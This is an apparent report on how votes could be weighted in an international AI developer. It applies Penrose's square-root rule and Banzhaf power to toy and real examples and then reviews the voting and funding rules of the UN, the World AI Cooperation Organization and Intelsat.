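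A hypothetical developer has five member countries, A to E, with populations of 1,600, 400, 400, 100 and 100 million. If votes follow population, A has 1,600 of 2,600 votes, or 61.5%. When more than half is required, A can pass any proposal alone and the others can pass nothing without it. A is decisive in all 16 coalitions it can join and no other member is ever decisive, so A has 100% of the power. If the members raise the threshold to two-thirds, A can no longer decide alone, but it keeps a veto because the other four have only 38.5% of the votes.

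### Penrose's square-root rule

Penrose asked how much influence a single citizen has in an international vote. That influence depends on whether the citizen's vote changes their country's position and whether the country's vote changes the result.

Suppose that a country has N = 2j + 1 voters and decides by simple majority. One citizen's vote matters only if the other 2j voters split exactly in half. If all of them vote independently and are equally likely to say yes or no, the probability of an even split is

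(2j)! / (j!)² × (1/2)^(2j)

For large numbers, Stirling's formula, a standard approximation for factorials, reduces this to 1/√(πj), or about √(2/(πN)). The chance is about 1 in 12,500 in a country of 100 million voters and about 1 in 50,000 in a country of 1.6 billion. The larger country has 16 times as many voters, but each has a quarter of the chance. For citizens of both countries to have equal influence, the larger country needs four times as much power in the international vote. In general, a country's power should be proportional to the square root of its population.

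The rule is about voting power, but a charter can only assign votes. As a first attempt, the five countries could use the square roots of their populations as votes. With populations in millions, the roots are 40, 20, 20, 10 and 10, which add up to 100. A majority then requires at least 60 votes, because every total is a multiple of ten.

A is decisive when its partners have between 20 and 50 votes. If they have fewer than 20, adding A's votes does not bring the total to 60, and if they have 60, they do not need A. The other four countries can form three groups with 20 votes, four with 30, three with 40 and two with 50, so A is decisive 12 times. B needs partners with 40 or 50 votes, and there are four such groups: A alone; A and D; A and E; and C, D and E. C is also decisive four times, by the same reasoning. D needs partners with exactly 50 votes, which only two groups have: A and E; and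 B, C and E. E is likewise decisive twice. The counts add up to 24, so A has 12/24, or 50%, of the power with 40% of the votes.

That is still too much for A under Penrose's rule. Słomczyński and Życzkowski (2007), in *From a toy model to the double square root voting system*, propose to correct it by raising the threshold to

½ × (1 + √Σw²)

where w is each member's share of the votes and Σw² is the sum of the squared shares. In the example, Σw² is 0.16 + 0.04 + 0.04 + 0.01 + 0.01 = 0.26. Its square root is about 0.51, so the threshold is about 75.5%, and a proposal needs 80 votes.

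Only six coalitions reach 80 votes: all five countries, all except B, all except C, all except D, all except E, and A, B and C without the two smallest. A belongs to all six and is decisive in each, because none would reach 80 without it. B belongs to five and is decisive in four, because the full group of five would still reach 80 without it. D belongs to four and is decisive in the two that have exactly 80 votes.

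| Country | Population (millions) | Votes | Times decisive, 60 votes needed | Power | Times decisive, 80 votes needed | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1,600 | 40 | 12 | 50.0% | 6 | 33.3% |
| B | 400 | 20 | 4 | 16.7% | 4 | 22.2% |
| C | 400 | 20 | 4 | 16.7% | 4 | 22.2% |
| D | 100 | 10 | 2 | 8.3% | 2 | 11.1% |
| E | 100 | 10 | 2 | 8.3% | 2 | 11.1% |

The higher threshold overcorrects, giving A a smaller share of the power than of the votes. Słomczyński and Życzkowski's formula assumes that if many members each voted by coin toss, the share of votes in favour would follow a bell curve centred on one half. The formula sets the threshold one standard deviation above the centre, where the curve is nearly straight, which makes each member's power almost proportional to its votes. But the method works only if every member has a small share of the votes, and A's share is too large. A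 threshold of 70 votes would do slightly better here, giving A 45.5% of the power, B and C 18.2% each, and D and E 9.1% each.

For the EU, countries' shares of the power would match their shares of the votes very closely. Słomczyński and Życzkowski calculated that, with 27 members including the United Kingdom, a threshold of 61.4% would give Germany 9.54% of the power from 9.55% of the votes, and Malta 0.66% of both.

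### Do citizens vote independently?

Penrose's rule assumes that every citizen votes as if tossing their own coin. A country of 100 million voters would then typically split by a margin of about 8,000 votes, or less than 0.01 per cent. Real national votes are almost never that close. People in the same country read the same news, follow the same parties and share interests, so their votes are correlated.

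In the extreme case where everyone in a country always agrees, a citizen's influence at home falls in proportion to the population N instead of √N, and votes proportional to population become the fair choice. Real countries fall between this case and the independent voting that the square-root law assumes. Życzkowski and Słomczyński (2011), in *Square root voting system, optimal threshold and π*, accept that correlated opinions cause departures from the law, but reply that there is no agreed model of the correlations, which differ from issue to issue and change over time. They also cite the mathematician Werner Kirsch's argument that correlations tend to weaken. They argue that a charter has to work for decades, so it should not build in today's patterns of opinion.

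That is a reasonable defence of ignoring particular alliances, but a weaker defence of using the square root. If some correlation is certain, assuming none is also a choice, and it favours smaller countries.

The Banzhaf index has a similar problem between countries because it treats all coalitions as equally likely, which suits a body whose alliances change from issue to issue. If American and Chinese allies regularly voted as two camps, a small unaligned country might be decisive far more often than the index predicts, while a loyal ally might almost never be. The theory also assumes that a government votes the way most of its citizens want, which is doubtful in many countries and meaningless in some.

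Słomczyński and Życzkowski list several bodies that use square-root votes, most of them scientific federations such as the International Genetics Federation and the International Mycological Association. The members of these federations have much less to disagree about than the members of an AI developer would. Square-root votes may appeal to governments as a compromise between equal votes and votes in proportion to population, whether or not they accept the derivation.

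Even so, the theory helps to explain why Spain and Poland were the main opponents of the double majority when EU governments negotiated it in 2003 and 2004. Słomczyński and Życzkowski calculated that the double majority would give Germany 11.9% of the power, compared with 9.5% under square-root votes, and Malta 1.6%, compared with 0.7%. The largest countries benefit from the population count and the smallest from the count of states. Every country in the middle, from Spain down to Ireland, has less power than it would under square-root votes.

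A double majority can also approve something that most people oppose. Życzkowski and Słomczyński imagine a union of seven countries with 100 million people. The largest has 49 million, three have 16 million each and three have 1 million each. In the largest country, 25 million people support a proposal and 24 million oppose it, so its government votes yes. The three smallest countries also vote yes. The three medium-sized countries vote no, because 12 million people in each oppose the proposal and 4 million support it. If both thresholds are one half, the proposal passes with four of the seven countries and 52% of the population, although only 39 million people want it. With square-root votes, it gets 10 votes out of 22 and fails. Życzkowski and Słomczyński chose these numbers to illustrate the problem, but the problem is real, and a vote weighted by population alone would also have it.

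### Six real countries

Suppose a developer had only six members: China, India, the United States, Nigeria, Germany and Lesotho. The table applies five of the formulas to them. Each cell gives the country's percentage of votes, followed in brackets by its percentage of Banzhaf power when a proposal needs more than half the votes to pass. The populations are from 2017 and the UN assessments are for 2019–2021, both taken from Lopez-Claros and colleagues, so the table illustrates the formulas rather than today's balance.

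| Country | Equal | Population | Square root | Contribution | Schwartzberg's average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| China | 16.7 (16.7) | 41.7 (33.3) | 32.0 (28.6) | 29.2 (0) | 29.2 (28.6) |
| India | 16.7 (16.7) | 40.3 (33.3) | 31.5 (28.6) | 2.0 (0) | 19.6 (21.4) |
| United States | 16.7 (16.7) | 9.8 (33.3) | 15.5 (14.3) | 53.4 (100) | 26.6 (28.6) |
| Nigeria | 16.7 (16.7) | 5.7 (0) | 11.9 (14.3) | 0.6 (0) | 7.7 (7.1) |
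| Germany | 16.7 (16.7) | 2.5 (0) | 7.8 (14.3) | 14.8 (0) | 11.3 (7.1) |
| Lesotho | 16.7 (16.7) | 0.1 (0) | 1.3 (0) | 0.0 (0) | 5.6 (7.1) |

In the population column, the United States has less than a quarter of China's votes but exactly as much power, because any two of the three largest countries can pass a proposal and no single one can, even with all three smaller members on its side. The votes of Nigeria, Germany and Lesotho therefore never affect the outcome. India and the United States together have only 50.04% of the votes, so a slight fall in their combined share would give the three smaller members some power.

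If votes are proportional to financial contributions, the United States has enough votes to make every decision alone. China pays more than a quarter of the costs, but its votes cannot change any outcome. China would probably not join on those terms, so a developer that wanted both countries would have to cap the largest share of votes or raise the threshold for passing a decision.

Nigeria and Germany have more power under the square-root rule than under any other rule except equal votes. Each has as much power as the United States, because either China or India can form a majority with any two of these three countries. Lesotho still has no power, because its 1.3% of the votes is never enough to turn a minority into a majority. Schwartzberg's average gives Lesotho exactly as much power as Germany, although Germany has twice as many votes and pays about 6,000 times as much. German taxpayers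 might reasonably question paying more for the same power.

Some of these jumps occur because six members can form only 64 coalitions. In a body with many members and no very large one, a member's share of the votes is usually much closer to its share of power. Among all 193 UN members, Schwartzberg's average would give China 10.3% of votes, the United States 9.0%, India 6.4%, Germany 2.6%, Nigeria 1.1% and Lesotho 0.2%. The choice of data makes more difference in a body like this, so negotiators who had settled on "a third for the economy" would still have to agree on how to measure it. Lopez-Claros and colleagues also tried replacing assessed contributions with GDP, half at market rates and half adjusted for local prices. India's share rose to 7.9%, a gain larger than Nigeria's entire share.

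### What a high threshold costs

In the example with countries A to E, raising the requirement from 60 votes to 80 reduces the number of coalitions that can pass a proposal from 14 of the 32 possible (44%) to six (19%). As the table showed, the smaller countries, B, C, D and E, are decisive exactly as often as before. Their shares of power rise only because A is decisive half as often.

Słomczyński and Życzkowski calculate that, in a body with many members, moving from a simple majority to their threshold cuts every member's absolute power by about 39%. The share of coalitions that can pass a proposal falls from about half to about 16%. For 193 members, the threshold would be only about 54%, according to the simplified formula in their 2011 paper, ½ + 1/√(πM), where M is the number of members. Raising the threshold by those few percentage points blocks many coalitions because, if 193 governments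 each voted by coin toss, the share of votes in favour would nearly always be close to half.

These figures are not forecasts. Under the same model, with 193 equal votes and a two-thirds threshold, a proposal would pass about twice in a million attempts. The General Assembly regularly reaches two-thirds majorities because governments talk before they vote and drop or amend proposals that would fail. The drawbacks of a high threshold are therefore mostly long negotiations and weaker texts. Delegates seem to notice these drawbacks. Forethought describes a survey of about 1,000 people who represent their countries at some 50 international organisations, in which organisations that decide by consensus got lower marks for solving problems.

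A high threshold also creates vetoes. Any member whose share of votes is larger than 100% minus the threshold can block a proposal alone, as A can in the example with 40 votes and as the United States can at the IMF. Founders who want an 80% threshold without a veto would have to keep every member's share at or below 20%.

Even Penrose's assumptions give a reason to keep the threshold close to 50%. If each country's votes are proportional to the square root of its population, a threshold of exactly 50% minimizes the average number of people who disagree with a decision, according to a result by Peter Morriss that Życzkowski and Słomczyński review. This goal conflicts with giving every citizen equal power, which requires a higher threshold.

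The harm a blocked vote does to an AI developer depends on what happens in the meantime. If members cannot agree on a new model specification, the old one stays in force, but if they cannot agree on a budget, the developer may be unable to pay for electricity and chips. The charter could therefore let the previous budget continue until a new one passes, and set the highest voting thresholds only for decisions that members cannot reverse.

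## One state, one vote: the United Nations and the World AI Cooperation Organization

The UN General Assembly has given every member one vote for 80 years. The rule spares members an argument over formulas and has a long record to judge it by. But the UN combines equal votes with a veto for five countries over the decisions that bind everyone, and a separate scale, based mostly on national income, determines how much each member pays.

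### How the UN decides

Under the UN Charter, the Assembly needs two-thirds of the members present and voting to decide important questions, which include the budget, the admission of members and recommendations on peace and security. Other questions need a simple majority. Members who abstain do not count as voting.

If all 193 members vote, a two-thirds majority takes 129 votes. By the UN's 2024 population estimates, the 129 smallest members have 8.7% of the world's people, close to Schwartzberg's older figure. A simple majority takes 97 votes, and the 97 smallest members have 3.4% of the world's people. Only 65 votes are needed to block a two-thirds majority, and the 65 smallest members together have about 77 million people, fewer than Germany.

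These exact coalitions are unlikely, since Chile, Sweden, Haiti and Nauru do not vote as a bloc. But small states do organise when they share an interest, as the Alliance of Small Island States has done on climate since 1990. Cheap access to a frontier model could easily be another such interest.

The imbalance does limited harm at the UN because most General Assembly resolutions are only recommendations. The Assembly's binding powers mainly concern the UN's own affairs, such as approving the budget, deciding what each member owes and appointing people to UN bodies. An AI developer's assembly would spend nearly all its time on binding decisions like these.

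In 1985 the US Congress voted to withhold part of the country's UN dues until the UN gave members votes on the budget in proportion to what they paid. The General Assembly refused to weight the votes, but it agreed in 1986 to seek consensus on budget matters, and it has passed most budgets by consensus since. Members kept their equal votes, but the largest payers gained something close to a veto over the budget in practice.

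The Security Council gives an explicit veto to five of its 15 members, the permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States). The other ten serve two-year terms. A decision of substance needs nine votes and fails if a permanent member votes against it, but not if one abstains. All UN members must carry out the Council's decisions. The General Assembly can admit a new member or appoint a Secretary-General only on the Council's recommendation.

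The UN's founders accepted the veto in 1945 because the United States and the Soviet Union would not have joined without it. The United States and China might well make the same demand of an AI developer, which would have a similar reason to agree. But today's indispensable AI powers are unlikely to be the same five countries that hold the UN veto, and the list will probably have changed again by 2045.

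Article 108 of the Charter makes the list almost impossible to change. An amendment needs the votes of two-thirds of all members, present or not, and then ratification by two-thirds of them, including all five permanent members. Each of the five can therefore block the removal of its own veto. Amendment can be reasonably quick when the five agree. The Assembly voted in December 1963 to enlarge the Council from 11 members to 15, and the change took effect in August 1965. No amendment has taken effect since 1973.

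UN members belong to five regional groups, and many UN bodies reserve seats for each, which softens these effects on smaller countries. On the 47-member Human Rights Council, Africa and Asia-Pacific have 13 seats each, Latin America and the Caribbean eight, the Western group seven and Eastern Europe six. This guarantees every region representation, but a group often puts forward exactly as many candidates as it has seats, so the rest of the General Assembly has no choice to make.

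The UN Charter puts competence and integrity first in hiring staff, with geographical spread as a secondary aim. A developer could sensibly copy the UN by reserving seats on its board and hiring its engineers through open competition.

### Dues and arrears

The UN's scale of assessments starts from each country's share of world income, averaged over several years, with discounts for low income per person and heavy foreign debt. Each member owes between 0.001% and 22% of the regular budget. For 2025–2027, the United States owes the maximum 22% and China owes 20%. The regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, so the United States owes roughly $760 million and the smallest payers about $35,000 each, though all have an equal vote.

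Many members pay late, and at the end of 2025 they owed the regular budget a record $1.57 billion, more than twice as much as a year earlier. In January 2026 Guterres warned governments of "imminent financial collapse" and said the cash could run out by July. By February the United States alone owed about $2.2 billion to the regular budget, including its dues for 2026, and around $2 billion more for peacekeeping. It paid about $160 million that month. The UN was still operating in September, but on a budget about 7% smaller than the previous year's.

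A UN rule makes the shortage worse. When the UN spends less than its budget, it must credit the difference to members, even if it underspent only because members had not paid. Guterres complained that the UN had to return cash that did not exist.

The UN's penalty for not paying dues is weak. A member whose arrears reach the amount it owed for the previous two full years loses its vote in the General Assembly, unless the Assembly accepts that it could not pay. A permanent member would still keep its veto in the Security Council. An AI developer with the same rule could go two years without a major member's money before that member faced any penalty, and it would still have to pay for electricity during that time.

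The amounts are also small by the standards of frontier AI. SoftBank's $41 billion investment in OpenAI would cover the UN's regular budget for nearly 12 years. The regular budget understates what the UN can do, because several UN agencies raise their own money. The World Food Programme, which has a 36-country board, raised almost $10 billion in 2024 and runs ships, aircraft and warehouses. So a UN body can handle a large and urgent operation. But the programme depends on voluntary contributions, and for 2025 it expected only about $6.4 billion after donors cut their funding. A developer that had signed a five-year contract for chips could not absorb a drop like that.

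### What the UN has built for AI

The Assembly created the UN's two main AI bodies, the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue, when it adopted resolution 79/325 without a vote on 26 August 2025. The panel covers only non-military AI. The Secretary-General proposes its 40 members and the Assembly appoints them. They serve for three years in a personal capacity, and no more than two may share a nationality.

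More than 2,600 people applied, and Guterres proposed a single list of 40. In February 2026 the Assembly approved it by 117 votes to two. The United States and Paraguay voted against, Tunisia and Ukraine abstained, and the other 72 member states did not vote. The American delegate argued that the panel went beyond the UN's mandate and that the UN should not dictate AI governance. The panel's 40 members included two Americans and two Chinese experts.

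This vote shows the strength of equal voting. The country with by far the most AI computing power objected, and its objection counted for as much as Paraguay's. The panel could go ahead because it needed very little from the United States. It published its preliminary report within five months, largely by reviewing evidence others had produced. It cannot compel companies to share information. But an assembly that outvoted the United States 117 to two on where to train a model would still have to buy the chips from an American designer, under American export rules.

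Governments, companies, researchers and campaigners exchange views at the Global Dialogue, which is due to meet again in New York in 2027. Its two co-chairs write a non-binding summary. Konstantinos Magliveras, a professor of international law in Greece, argues that none of these UN initiatives can lead to binding regulation. He blames the UN for leaving a gap that others will fill.

That criticism is harsh, because the bodies are new and were never meant to make binding law. They do show how far the UN's reach exceeds its capacity. In less than a year, the UN gave every government a seat in a discussion and put together a panel that few governments opposed. But it has no chips, cloud capacity or model licences to hand out, as the Russian analyst Anna Sytnik points out in *Интеллектуальное большинство*, an article in the newspaper *Kommersant*. Sytnik considers this the main reason to have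 a second organisation.

### The World AI Cooperation Organization

China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed the World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) in July 2025, and 29 countries signed its founding Agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes WAICO as an independent intergovernmental organisation that follows the purposes of the UN Charter. WAICO's headquarters are in Shanghai, and the Chinese government keeps the official copy of the Agreement and receives the ratifications.

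WAICO's stated purposes are to make AI available to all, expand cooperation, narrow the gap between countries and address risks jointly. Magliveras's article-by-article analysis of the Agreement lists more specific functions. WAICO is to match countries that need AI with those that can supply it, build skills, align national strategies and technical standards, and encourage joint work on open-source AI. The list does not include training a frontier model. The open-source clause comes closest, and since the Council may create subsidiary bodies, members could perhaps set up a laboratory under that clause without a new treaty.

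The Agreement limits WAICO to civilian AI. That limit works for training courses and weather forecasts, but a developer would find it much harder to keep, because the same general model can write software for a hospital or an army. Once the model's weights are public, nobody can check which of these it is being used for.

WAICO has only two permanent organs, the Council and the Secretariat. The Council, where each member has one vote, makes decisions and elects a chairperson, taking regional balance into account. The Secretariat carries out the decisions. WAICO has no equivalent of the UN Security Council, so no member has permanent status or an explicit veto. On paper, this makes voting more equal than in the UN.

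The Council first seeks consensus. If every effort at consensus fails, a proposal passes with two-thirds of the members present and voting, provided at least two-thirds of all members attend. Magliveras calculates that, with 29 members, any 13 could carry a decision, but the correct minimum is 14. Two-thirds of 29 is 19.33, so 20 members must attend, and two-thirds of 20 is 13.33, so 14 must vote in favour.

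| Members | Needed for a quorum | Votes needed if only a quorum attends and all vote | Votes needed if every member votes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 29 | 20 | 14 | 20 |
| 38 | 26 | 18 | 26 |

The first row matters because the Agreement enters into force after only three ratifications. In a WAICO of three members, two could meet, but both would have to agree on a decision because one vote out of two is only half. This is contrary to Magliveras's worry that one member could decide.

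Abstentions could change all these figures. If the Council follows the General Assembly and treats members who abstain as not voting, a single vote in favour would be enough when everyone else present abstains. Founders of a developer can prevent this by requiring a minimum number of votes in favour, as the Security Council does by requiring nine.

Equal votes also mean that the other members can outvote China. Of the first 37 countries to sign, the 25 least populous could pass a proposal against China, Indonesia, Pakistan, Brazil, Russia and seven others, though together they have only about 13% of the group's population. Whether they would do so depends a good deal on who funds the organization.

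### How WAICO is to be funded

Members owe annual contributions on a scale that the Council will set. The scale will be based on each country's class in the Universal Postal Union, the UN agency that coordinates international mail, and the Council may also consider a country's level of development and ability to pay. The Postal Union has ten classes and an extra one for the least developed countries. Its members choose their own class, and the gap between the highest and lowest payments is far narrower than in the UN, where the ratio is 22,000 to one.

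A narrow scale suits an organisation that mostly holds meetings and courses. If it had to pay for data centres, either the poorest members would owe too much or the richest would owe too little, and the shortfall would have to come from elsewhere. The Agreement lets WAICO accept money from governments, companies, individuals and other organisations, provided the Council approves and the gift does not distort WAICO's purposes. WAICO may also keep lawful revenue from joint projects, which for a developer could include selling access to a model.

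Sytnik notes that the Agreement lacks a limit on the share that one donor may provide, a public register of receipts and a procedure for conflicts of interest. The Council's approval is some protection, because a majority of small members could turn down a gift that comes with conditions. It protects less against dependence, which can build up through a series of gifts that each look harmless, until one donor pays for most of the staff and members can no longer afford to refuse its next gift.

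### Founders, ratifications and absentees

The first 29 signatories included 10 African and 12 Asian countries, along with Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Brazil, Cuba and Venezuela, according to Reuters' *Twenty-nine countries sign agreement to establish global AI cooperation body*. Fudan University's *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Holds Meets with Foreign Representatives* (2026) records eight more signings on 30 and 31 July, by Brunei, Dominica, Georgia, Iran, Sudan, Tanzania, Togo and Vietnam. By 12 August China's foreign minister was citing 38 founders, and the number was still 38 in November.

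*After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* cites a Chinese estimate that the first 37 countries have nearly half of the world's population. It was published by SESEC, a project that represents European standards bodies in China. The estimate looks high, because the UN's 2024 figures put their combined population at about 3.3 billion, or 40% of the world's total. More than two-fifths of those people live in China.

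A country that signs the Agreement becomes a full member only when it ratifies. China's legislature ratified it on 6 November 2026 (Xinhua's *Roundup* (2026)), and a foreign ministry spokesman said three days later that China was the first to do so (Yicai's *外交部：中国率先批准《关于成立世界人工智能合作组织的协定》体现真诚意愿和坚定承诺* (2026)). Russia's government accepted the Agreement later that month. Klerk.ru's *Россия стала соучредителем Всемирной организации сотрудничества в области ИИ* gives 26 November as the date when both the Russian decree and the Agreement take effect. The date for the Agreement may be a mistake, because it needs three ratifications and the site names no third country.

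No member of the G7 or the European Union has joined. Sytnik finds the absences within BRICS more revealing. Seven of its 11 members signed, while India, Egypt, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates did not. In their declaration from a September meeting in India, BRICS leaders welcomed the Shanghai AI conference but did not mention the organisation, which was founded on the eve of the conference. India itself wants to speak for developing countries, and Sytnik expects it to join only if members prove to have real influence over decisions. Bangladesh chose to be an observer, and Singapore was still considering its invitation.

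Kazakhstan will be an early test of whether a country can belong to both the American and Chinese camps. In June 2026 it joined Pax Silica, an American-led alliance on AI supply chains, and the next month it signed the WAICO Agreement. The Agreement does not forbid this, but the US government has drafted a warning that countries that also join the Chinese system may lose their place in the American one. A developer that wanted members from both camps would face the same pressure under any voting rule.

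### Critics and supporters

Critics of WAICO mostly accept that its voting rule is fair, but they worry about who shapes a decision before the vote. Sytnik points out that WAICO has no independent scientific body, although it aims to help align technical standards. Members without their own experts would then have to rely on drafts from members that have them, and China has far more experts than any other member. The Agreement also calls for regional balance in the chair and the Secretariat without requiring rotation, and it leaves disputes to consultation, with no compulsory arbitration.

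These defects would be fairly easy to fix. The Council could create a scientific committee as a subsidiary body or use the UN panel's reports, and it could write rotation into its rules of procedure. Compulsory arbitration would probably need an amendment.

A deeper objection concerns China's aims for the organisation. Before the signing, Basu predicted in *China's Pivot on Global AI* (2026) that China would use WAICO to build agreement among developing countries and then coordinate their positions at the UN. Michael Caster of the free-speech group ARTICLE 19 goes further in CEIAS's *China's World AI Cooperation Organization and the future of AI governance* (2026), a collection of expert comments. Caster argues that officials who train together and adopt common standards come to accept China's state-centred approach as normal, even if WAICO never replaces an existing body.

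Veronika Blablová, a researcher at CEIAS, a Central European institute for Asian studies, is less alarmed. She thinks, from the evidence so far, that WAICO is mostly a new framework for what China already does with individual countries. China's first promises to developing countries fit that description: 5,000 training places, AI centres run with regional groups, and a weather-warning system for 30 countries. China provides all of this and can decide who gets what unless the Council gains control of it.

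Supporters reply that somebody has to provide the technology. Xinhua's *Mankind creates first global intergovernmental AI cooperation organization* (2026) reports that Xi Jinping, China's president, presented WAICO as a response to developing countries' call, and that Kazakhstan's president said it could become a leading institution. Guterres attended the signing and called WAICO a "natural development" of an initiative Xi proposed in 2023. Sytnik sees Western groups as closed clubs that add to the pressure on China. Blablová agrees that WAICO's attraction is access to AI, and adds that China may look like the steadier partner after abrupt changes in American policy on access to frontier models.

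The supporters make the stronger case about demand. Thirty-eight governments signed within a month, and most of them have little prospect of building a frontier model alone. But so far the members vote only on cooperation around models that others develop. A country that receives a Chinese model through WAICO is in much the same position as one that downloads it directly, unless its vote affects how the model is trained.

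### A developer run on UN rules

If a developer copied the UN's rules, with an equal vote for each state, a council where five members hold vetoes, and a secretariat, the results would vary considerably from one decision to the next.

A veto in the Security Council can keep a country out of the UN even when the General Assembly would readily admit it. The Soviet Union used its veto so often in the UN's first decade that many applicants waited for years. The deadlock broke in 1955, when the great powers agreed to admit 16 countries at once. In April 2024 the United States vetoed full membership for Palestine, which 12 of the Security Council's 15 members supported. An AI developer could leave admissions to its assembly, as WAICO leaves them to its Council, and lose very little.

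The budget would pass. The Assembly nearly always approves the UN's budget in time, and it approved the 2026 budget on 30 December 2025. The UN's problem is collecting the money. A developer would need payment in advance, or a reserve large enough to finish a training run after a major member stopped paying.

The UN's habits would work badly for choosing what to train. Delegates reach consensus partly by adding each other's requests, and they seldom remove old ones. Guterres told governments in 2025 that the UN system had supported 27,000 meetings the year before and that its secretariat had produced 1,100 reports. Extra reports cost a little money and go unread, but a model with 193 priorities would probably not be at the frontier in any of them. The assembly could instead vote on a total for each broad purpose, such as languages or medicine, and leave the rest to the staff.

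The UN is best at agreeing on texts, so the model specification is its most promising task. All 193 members of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture, adopted a recommendation on the ethics of AI in 2021, and the General Assembly adopted its first resolution on safe AI without a vote in 2024. But negotiators usually reach agreement by choosing words that each side can interpret in its own way. A phrase such as "respect for cultural diversity" does not specify how a model should answer a question about apostasy or a disputed border. The staff who write the training examples would have to decide, so in practice they would determine the specification.

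Giving every state an equal vote also creates a risk of censorship. According to V-Dem, a research institute in Sweden, autocracies slightly outnumbered democracies in 2024. Basu warns that Chinese-made models may censor material on subjects such as the right to protest wherever they run. A majority of governments might sincerely vote for the same restriction, and the people affected would have no vote.

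The UN's response to Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 gives an idea of how fast it could withdraw a harmful model. Russia vetoed a Security Council resolution the day after the invasion. The General Assembly then met in emergency session and condemned the invasion by 141 votes to five, six days after it began. That was fast for 193 governments, but the resolution was only a recommendation, and a model can do a great deal of damage in six days. If one of the Security Council's five permanent members had built its own services on the model, it could veto the withdrawal. A safety officer with the power to act alone would avoid both the delay and the veto.

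The Assembly's slowness might be an advantage in deciding whether to release a model's weights, but a two-thirds vote would give the decision to governments that mostly have no frontier model and would like one. A country that feared misuse would need 64 others to join it in voting against release. A veto would protect against a reckless release, but it would also let a country with a large AI industry block every release to protect its own companies.

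An equal vote helps poorer countries most in setting rules for sharing benefits, but they can also use it to demand too much. In 1970 the Assembly declared the minerals of the deep seabed the common heritage of mankind, by 108 votes to none with 14 abstentions. The treaty that followed in 1982 obliged mining companies to transfer technology to developing countries. Most industrial countries stayed out until a second agreement removed that obligation in 1994, and the United States has never joined. Members that hold the AI chips could likewise leave an international developer over its sharing rules.

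The UN is worst at removing its leadership. The Charter has no procedure for dismissing a Secretary-General, so members can only wait for the term to end, when any permanent member of the Security Council can veto reappointment. In 1996 the United States vetoed a second term for Boutros Boutros-Ghali, although the other 14 Council members supported him.

An assembly without vetoes can dismiss a director, but its members may do so under pressure from a major funder. In 2002 the United States, which paid 22% of the budget, pressed the members of the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons to remove their director-general, José Bustani. They did so by 48 votes to seven, with 43 abstentions. Because abstentions did not count, the votes of about a third of the 145 member states were enough. A tribunal later ruled the dismissal unlawful. A developer could require a majority of all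 its members to dismiss its director, so that governments which wanted the director gone would have to vote for it openly.

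## Votes tied to investment: Intelsat and the proposals based on it

Intelsat, which built the first worldwide network of communications satellites, tied its members' votes to how much they invested and paid them a return on that investment. At the UN, by contrast, a country's vote does not depend on what it pays. Intelsat is a rare case of governments jointly building an expensive commercial technology. The philosopher William MacAskill has drafted a plan for an AI developer based on it.

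### The 1964 agreements

The United States had the rockets and the technical lead to build a satellite network alone. Without government action, the telephone company AT&T would probably have built one. It was working on medium-altitude satellites, which need expensive ground stations, and most telephone traffic ran between the United States and Europe. But the US government wanted a quick win in the space race and a system that reached poorer countries, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025), by MacAskill and Rose Hadshar.

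In August 1962 Congress provided for a private company, COMSAT, to set up a global satellite system with other countries. Within a month the US government had decided to keep the UN and developing countries out of the negotiations. It expected them to want one vote per country, and it feared the Soviet Union would stall any talks at the UN. European governments considered threatening to build a rival system, but realised they lacked the technology and bargained for the best terms they could get.

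Intelsat's founding agreements opened for signature in Washington on 20 August 1964. The UK Government's official text, *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), lists 19 countries with a quota for each. A country's quota was its share of the costs, ownership and votes. The United States had 61%, Britain 8.4%, France and West Germany 6.1% each, and Vatican City 0.05%. The quotas were based on estimates of international telephone traffic. Long domestic calls also counted, which helped the United States because of Hawaii, Guam and Puerto Rico.

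A simple majority of votes settled ordinary matters, so COMSAT, which voted for the United States, could settle them alone. On 14 listed matters, including budgets, large contracts and the type of satellite, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's by at least 12.5. With the American quota at 61, a listed matter needed 73.5 votes. The other members had 39 between them, so nothing on the list could pass without the United States. The Europeans had 30.5 of those 39 votes, so they could block a listed matter if they voted together.

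The block was temporary for some matters. If members had not agreed on a budget, contract, launch or satellite type for the first global system after 60 days, the required margin fell to 8.5 votes, exactly the combined votes of Canada, Australia and Japan. New members' quotas came proportionally from everyone else's, up to a combined 17%, so the American share could never fall below 83% of 61%, or 50.6%, still a majority. Members made most decisions unanimously, but it is easier to agree when everyone knows who would win a vote.

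Intelsat was financed like a business. Members' contributions were based on an estimated cost of $200 million, or about $2 billion in today's money. Users of the satellites paid charges that covered running costs, repaid the members' capital and compensated them for its use. Members received the repayment and compensation in proportion to their quotas. A member that fell three months behind on its payments lost its rights, much sooner than it would have at the UN. COMSAT managed the system and also cast most of the votes on how well it was run.

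### The 1971 agreement

The United States got these terms quickly by promising to renegotiate them. The 1964 text called for permanent arrangements that would be open to every member of the International Telecommunication Union and give all parties a say in general policy. Talks began in 1969, and the new agreement entered into force in February 1973. COMSAT lost management of the system after a transition that ended in 1979.

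The *Agreement Relating to the International Telecommunications Satellite Organization “INTELSAT”* (1971) set up an assembly of governments and a separate meeting of investors, each with one vote per member. A board of governors held most of the power and approved budgets, contracts and prices. It had about 20 seats for the largest investors and for groups that pooled their shares, plus up to five for regional groups of small investors. Each governor's votes matched the investment share of the members they represented, and a member's investment share followed its share of the traffic. No governor could cast more than 40% of the votes, and any excess was divided equally among the other governors.

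The board tried to reach unanimity. If it failed, a proposal on a matter of substance could pass in either of two ways:

- At least four governors voted for it, and together they held two-thirds of the votes.
- All the governors except three voted for it, however few votes they held.

A country with 40% of the votes therefore could not pass anything alone, since it needed at least three other governors with another 26.7% of the votes between them. It could not block anything alone either, because on a board of 25, the other 22 governors could overrule the United States and two allies. This rule is cleverer than the one from 1964. An AI developer could use it to give its largest funder a lot of influence without a veto.

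A country's share of Intelsat votes rose as its people used the satellites more, so it could not simply buy more votes. An AI developer could measure use of its models and allot votes in the same way. Poor countries would still start with very few votes, because they would have to afford the service before gaining any influence.

### What Intelsat achieved, and for whom

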